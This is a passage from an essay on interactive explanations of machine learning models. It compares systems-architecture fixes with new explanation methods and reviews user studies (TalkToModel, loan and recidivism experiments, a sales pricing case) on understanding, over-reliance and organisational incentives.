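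A system called TalkToModel illustrates the problem. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe how it answers typed questions about a model. It translates each question into a small query language, runs the query and puts the result into a prepared sentence. If the user asks which features matter, it runs KernelSHAP and four versions of LIME, and normally shows the result that scores highest on a test of faithfulness. The test adds small random changes to the features that a method ranks highest, and measures how much the output moves:

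score = average of | f(x) − f(x + random changes to the top features) |

The software calculates this for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half of the features, and adds up the scores.

The invented scoring rule from earlier has only two features, so the test uses just the top-ranked one. For the applicant with £30,000 and one missed payment, SHAP ranks income first (−2, against −1.5 for missed payments). A sensitivity method, which reports how much the score changes with each feature, ranks missed payments first (−3, against 2 for income). If the random changes are equally large in the rule's own units, changing missed payments moves the score 1.5 times as much as changing income, so the sensitivity method does better on the test. Yet SHAP correctly explains why this applicant scored below the average, so using the test in effect assumes that the user was asking about sensitivity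 instead.

Even a faithful explanation may not be useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist has already found the lesion, and the map does not help with the diagnosis or the next step, it adds nothing.

They also consider the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as happened in deep learning. They reply that deep learning could measure its progress clearly by predictive accuracy, and that explanation research has no equivalent. This is a good reply, but a system in daily use could help provide the missing measure by recording whether people who read explanations catch more of the model's mistakes. Moshkovitz and colleagues include the lack of practical interactive pipelines among the field's foundational problems, and they do not want researchers to stop developing methods. They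 therefore disagree with Labarta and colleagues more about what should come first than about what is needed.

Some methods are already adequate for some questions. One run of the model is enough to check whether a proposed counterfactual changes its decision, so a bank can tell an applicant what would have changed the decision. TreeSHAP's values are exact once the user has chosen a background dataset and a way to treat missing features. But the methods available to a hospital that wants to know whether a cancer detector uses the same signs as a doctor are much less reliable.

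### Models that need no separate explainer

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and one of Moshkovitz's co-authors, proposed a more radical alternative in a 2019 paper. She argued that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models people can understand directly, instead of using complex models and explaining them afterwards.

The central argument is that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. Suppose simple rules agree with a bank's model on 90% of 10,000 loan decisions. The rules misdescribe the other 1,000 decisions, and perhaps some of the 9,000 as well, because they may reach the same result as the model for different reasons.

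With the invented scoring rule, the bank can show an applicant the whole calculation. It needs no altered copies of the application, random seeds or amortised explainer, and producing the explanation takes no longer than calculating the score. Rudin's proposal would therefore solve much of the response-time problem by changing the model instead of the system around it. The bank would still need an audit record of which rule, pass mark and version of the applicant's data it used in March, but that record would be smaller.

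Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where feasible, but acknowledge that nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model. An organisation already using a complex model would have to replace it with an interpretable one, and might lose some accuracy. One of the experiments below suggests that people can also misuse a model simple enough to read.

### What people can do with interactive explanations

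People who use explanations say they want to question them. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-four of the 26 brought up interactive dialogue themselves when asked what would make explanations easier to use. When asked what such a dialogue should offer, 24 wanted it to state how accurate each explanation was, 23 wanted to ask follow-up questions and 21 wanted answers in real time.

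These answers support both sides, since the practitioners wanted better systems but also wanted to know whether the explanations were right. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method. They would need help to judge an explanation's accuracy even if the system produced it quickly.

The best experimental evidence for the systems diagnosis comes from TalkToModel. Slack and colleagues compared it with a popular point-and-click dashboard, using a model that predicts diabetes. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level knowledge of it. Each participant used each tool to answer five questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient.

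If unanswered questions count as wrong, the health workers got 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The machine-learning group got 94% and 46%. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Both tools could answer every question, so TalkToModel helped mainly by making the answers easier to find. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer them, participants had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features.

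However, the questions tested whether people could find what the software had calculated, not whether they could tell when the model was wrong about a patient. Slack and colleagues left trials in doctors' offices and other workplaces to later research.

Interaction can also help people learn how a model behaves. For *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 online workers to study an algorithm that sorted applicants to graduate school into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants could change an applicant's details and see the new decision, while others browsed fixed examples. Some also saw how much each detail contributed to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the details the algorithm considered. Everyone then answered 12 questions about the algorithm, including which of two changes would help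 an applicant more.

| What participants saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of details only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples with contributions | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Editable examples | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Editable examples with contributions | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interaction added about two correct answers and 4.75 minutes. The averages in their table give differences of about 1.6 answers and 4.3 minutes, apparently because the reported comparison counted the control group among people with static explanations. Some of the gain in correct answers may come from the extra time people spent with the interactive versions. Trust did not change, and some participants who understood the algorithm still disliked the idea of a machine making the decision.

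### Understanding and better decisions

People who understand a model better do not necessarily make better decisions with it. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested this on three tasks, with 1,296 online workers for each. Workers predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, or identified a person's profession from a short biography.

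The static explanation highlighted the details or words that most affected the model's prediction. The interactive one also let people change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see the new prediction. People had room to improve. In one of the defendant tasks, people without help were right on 60.9% of ordinary cases, while the model was right on 68.4%. In the two defendant tasks, people with interactive explanations were more likely to find the help useful, but their decisions did not improve.

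Liu and colleagues then looked at which details participants considered important in the defendant tasks. Those with interactive explanations were more likely to focus on age and race, and less likely to identify the features that mattered most to the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. The researchers suggest that being able to experiment may reinforce people's existing biases. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

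Conversation can make people rely on a model too much. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications each. Participants first decided alone, then saw the model's advice and could change their minds. One group got no explanations, and the other four could explore the same five kinds of explanation through different interfaces. The model was right 70% of the time.

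| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched when wrong and the model was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when right and the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

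Explanations made people follow the model more often, including when it was wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were small and not statistically significant. Someone who always followed the model would have been right 70% of the time, which is better than any group's average. So relying on the model more was not a mistake in itself, but the explanations did not help people recognise when they should have ignored it.

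People who talked to GPT-4 were the least likely to stick to a correct answer. They were also worse than the other groups that received explanations at identifying the features that mattered to the model. He et al. suspect that a fluent conversation makes people think they understand the model better than they do. Developers have since replaced GPT-4 with much stronger models, which may choose more suitable explanations but are also more fluent, so the problem could get worse.

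Professional experience doesn't necessarily protect people from this. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) reports that data scientists in a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues frequently misused and over-trusted tools for interpreting models. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), which reviews software that helps clinicians make decisions, concludes that explanations may not always meet clinicians' needs better than no explanation.

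These experiments are a serious problem for the systems diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used models that were plain weighted sums, so the explanations could show exactly what the model did. Nobody had to deal with outdated explanations or missing records, and recalculating such a simple model takes almost no time. Bad methods and bad systems therefore do not explain why participants in Liu and colleagues' study failed to make better decisions.

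Supporters of the diagnosis can reply that most of these participants were online workers who judged only a few cases. A loan officer who used the same tool for a year might learn where the model tends to fail. An engineer looking for a bug also has a different task, and can test a suspicion by changing the model. Both replies are reasonable, but they need evidence from long-term use, which researchers have hardly begun to collect. For now, the experiments suggest that interactive explanations help people find information and learn how a model behaves, but give little reason to expect better decisions about individual cases.

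### What stops people from using explanations

The best theoretical support for blaming delay and inconvenience comes from a 1999 review of studies of explanations in expert systems, which predates most of today's methods. In it, the information systems researchers Shirley Gregor and Izak Benbasat concluded that people look at explanations when something surprises them, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular piece of knowledge to solve a problem, but not if doing so takes too much effort.

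TalkToModel's results fit this theory, since people answered more questions when the answers were easier to reach. The earlier finding that a half-second delay made people explore less data also fits. But the theory also requires people to have a reason to look, and a faster system reduces the effort without giving them one.

Ehsan and colleagues give the strongest rival account. They build on the computer scientist Mark Ackerman's idea of a gap between what people need socially and what technology can support. Their main example is an unnamed technology company that spent $5 million on software to recommend prices to its sales staff. The software was 90% accurate and showed its confidence and the three most important features beside each recommendation. Only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those found it useful.

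One of the researchers worked with the company for a year to find out why. Inexperienced sellers felt unable to disagree with such an expensive system, so they avoided it. Experienced sellers thought they knew better than the system. One seller did not know what to do with the numbers or what the confidence score referred to. Sellers normally worked in teams of five, but the software treated each of them as working alone. Anyone who overrode a recommendation faced audits and escalations, so it was easier to ignore the software altogether.

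The sellers wanted to know what their colleagues had done with similar recommendations. The researchers set up a shared spreadsheet in which sellers recorded whether they had accepted a borderline recommendation and gave a short reason. Within a week it had more than 400 entries, and use of the pricing software rose from 10% to 42%. The company then built the same information into the software, showing beside each recommendation who had done what, when and why, and use rose to 87%.

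None of the reasons that Ehsan and colleagues report concerns slow, inconsistent or outdated explanations. Sellers even left their normal software to use the spreadsheet because it had information they needed, which supports the part of Gregor and Benbasat's theory that a faster system does not address. The audits also show a risk of more record-keeping, since a record that creates work or blame for people who disagree with a model can discourage them from using the model at all.

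A systems advocate could rightly answer that the remedy was itself an information system, in the broad sense that includes people and their working practices, because it stored people's decisions and reasons and displayed them at the right moment. X-SYS could store such a history too, since it logs users' actions. But a team that started from X-SYS's four quality attributes might have made the price explanations faster and easier to trace without discovering that sellers wanted to hear from their colleagues.

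The jump from 10% to 87% is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from one company with no comparison group, and the researchers' year of interviews and workshops may itself have made sellers more interested. Ehsan and colleagues also do not report whether the sellers set better prices.

Their second case, a prototype that analysed patients' social media posts for mental health clinicians, shows a difficulty that is harder to solve with software. The clinicians worried about liability if the tool showed a patient getting worse when they were not in a position to act. A faster or better-recorded explanation would make that problem more pressing.

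### Explanation as a formality

An organisation may also have little interest in letting people question its model. Jessica Newman argues in the Brookings commentary *Explainability won't save AI* that engineers' needs and companies' wish to avoid legal trouble come before users' needs. The commentary also describes interviews with 20 IBM designers, who had to balance explanations against other goals, such as protecting proprietary data.

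A bank that only wants to satisfy an auditor has a reason to keep good records but not to build an interactive tool. It may even prefer explanations that nobody can question. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* warns that explanations can obscure who is accountable for a decision, for instance if a list of features distracts from the managers who chose to use the model.

A clear explanation can also cause trouble for the organisation that provides it. Newman gives the example of students in England whose grades came from a simple algorithm that favoured rich schools by taking account of each school's past results. The students protested when they learned how it worked, because the explanation was easy to understand and showed that the system was unfair. An organisation that fears such protests has a reason to keep its explanations vague.

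There is little evidence, however, that explanation is mostly a formality. Only 8.8% of the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed gave regulatory compliance as a goal. But they were describing their own projects and may have been reluctant to call their own work a formality, so the survey does not settle the question.

Proponents of the systems view reply that better architecture makes explanations cheaper, which should persuade organisations that are merely reluctant to pay. This is plausible for an insurer that gave up on a useful tool because it was too slow, but much less so for a company that does not want customers to ask questions. A court ruling like the one against Dun & Bradstreet would probably affect such a company more than a new architecture would.

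### What architecture can repair

Even where systems are the obstacle, the usual remedies solve some problems completely and others only in part.

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | The wait when someone repeats a question | The wait for a new question, or an error in the stored answer |
| Versioning | Doubt about which model an explanation describes | Doubt about which model is better |
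| Logging | Disputes about what someone saw | Failure to understand it |
| Access control | Private data reaching the wrong people | An organisation's refusal to explain |
| A shared message format | The need to rebuild the tool to add a method | Disagreement between two methods |

Missing records are the clearest evidence for the systems diagnosis. A hospital can store the model version with each heat map without a new explanation method, but if nobody stores it, a new method can't recover it. Outdated explanations don't require a new method either, because software can mark an explanation as belonging to an old model as soon as someone installs a new one.

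The claim that better architecture is enough without new methods is weakest for response time. Reusing stored model runs made LIME at most about 20 times as fast, while new methods such as TreeSHAP and FastSHAP were much faster still. Engineers who favour the systems diagnosis can reply that these methods now exist, and that the engineer with the skin photographs could not easily adopt one because all the code depended on LIME. That is a good answer for tree models and image classifiers, but not for large language models, for which a graph that explains a single word can take several seconds to produce.

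Inconsistent answers have several causes, and better architecture can remove only some of them. A fixed seed and careful caching prevent the same question from getting two different answers, but they only hide LIME's random variation. If two methods give different results because they address different questions, a person has to decide which question matters to the user, although software can store that decision.

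Over-reliance is even harder to fix. One common suggestion is to make people decide before they see the model's advice. Participants in the study by He and colleagues did this, and the study's second scripted chat also asked people to compare their own reasons with the model's. Neither step prevented over-reliance.

An explanation system could at least measure the problem. Suppose a bank records each loan officer's first decision, the model's advice, the explanation and the final decision. The bank can't use refused applications to check who was right, because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. But it could tell its officers that it will occasionally mix in old applications with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong. If officers were initially right about 30 of these and kept their answer in only 10, the explanations or the advice would be leading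 them to abandon two-thirds of their correct decisions.

To test whether the explanations were to blame, the bank could hide them for half of the test cases, chosen at random. If officers kept 17 of 30 correct answers without explanations and 10 of 30 with them, that would suggest the explanations were harmful, although the bank would need more cases to be confident. It could then try a different method or display and repeat the test. These tests would provide the kind of task-based measure that Moshkovitz and colleagues want, and they depend on the records and replaceable methods that Labarta and colleagues recommend.
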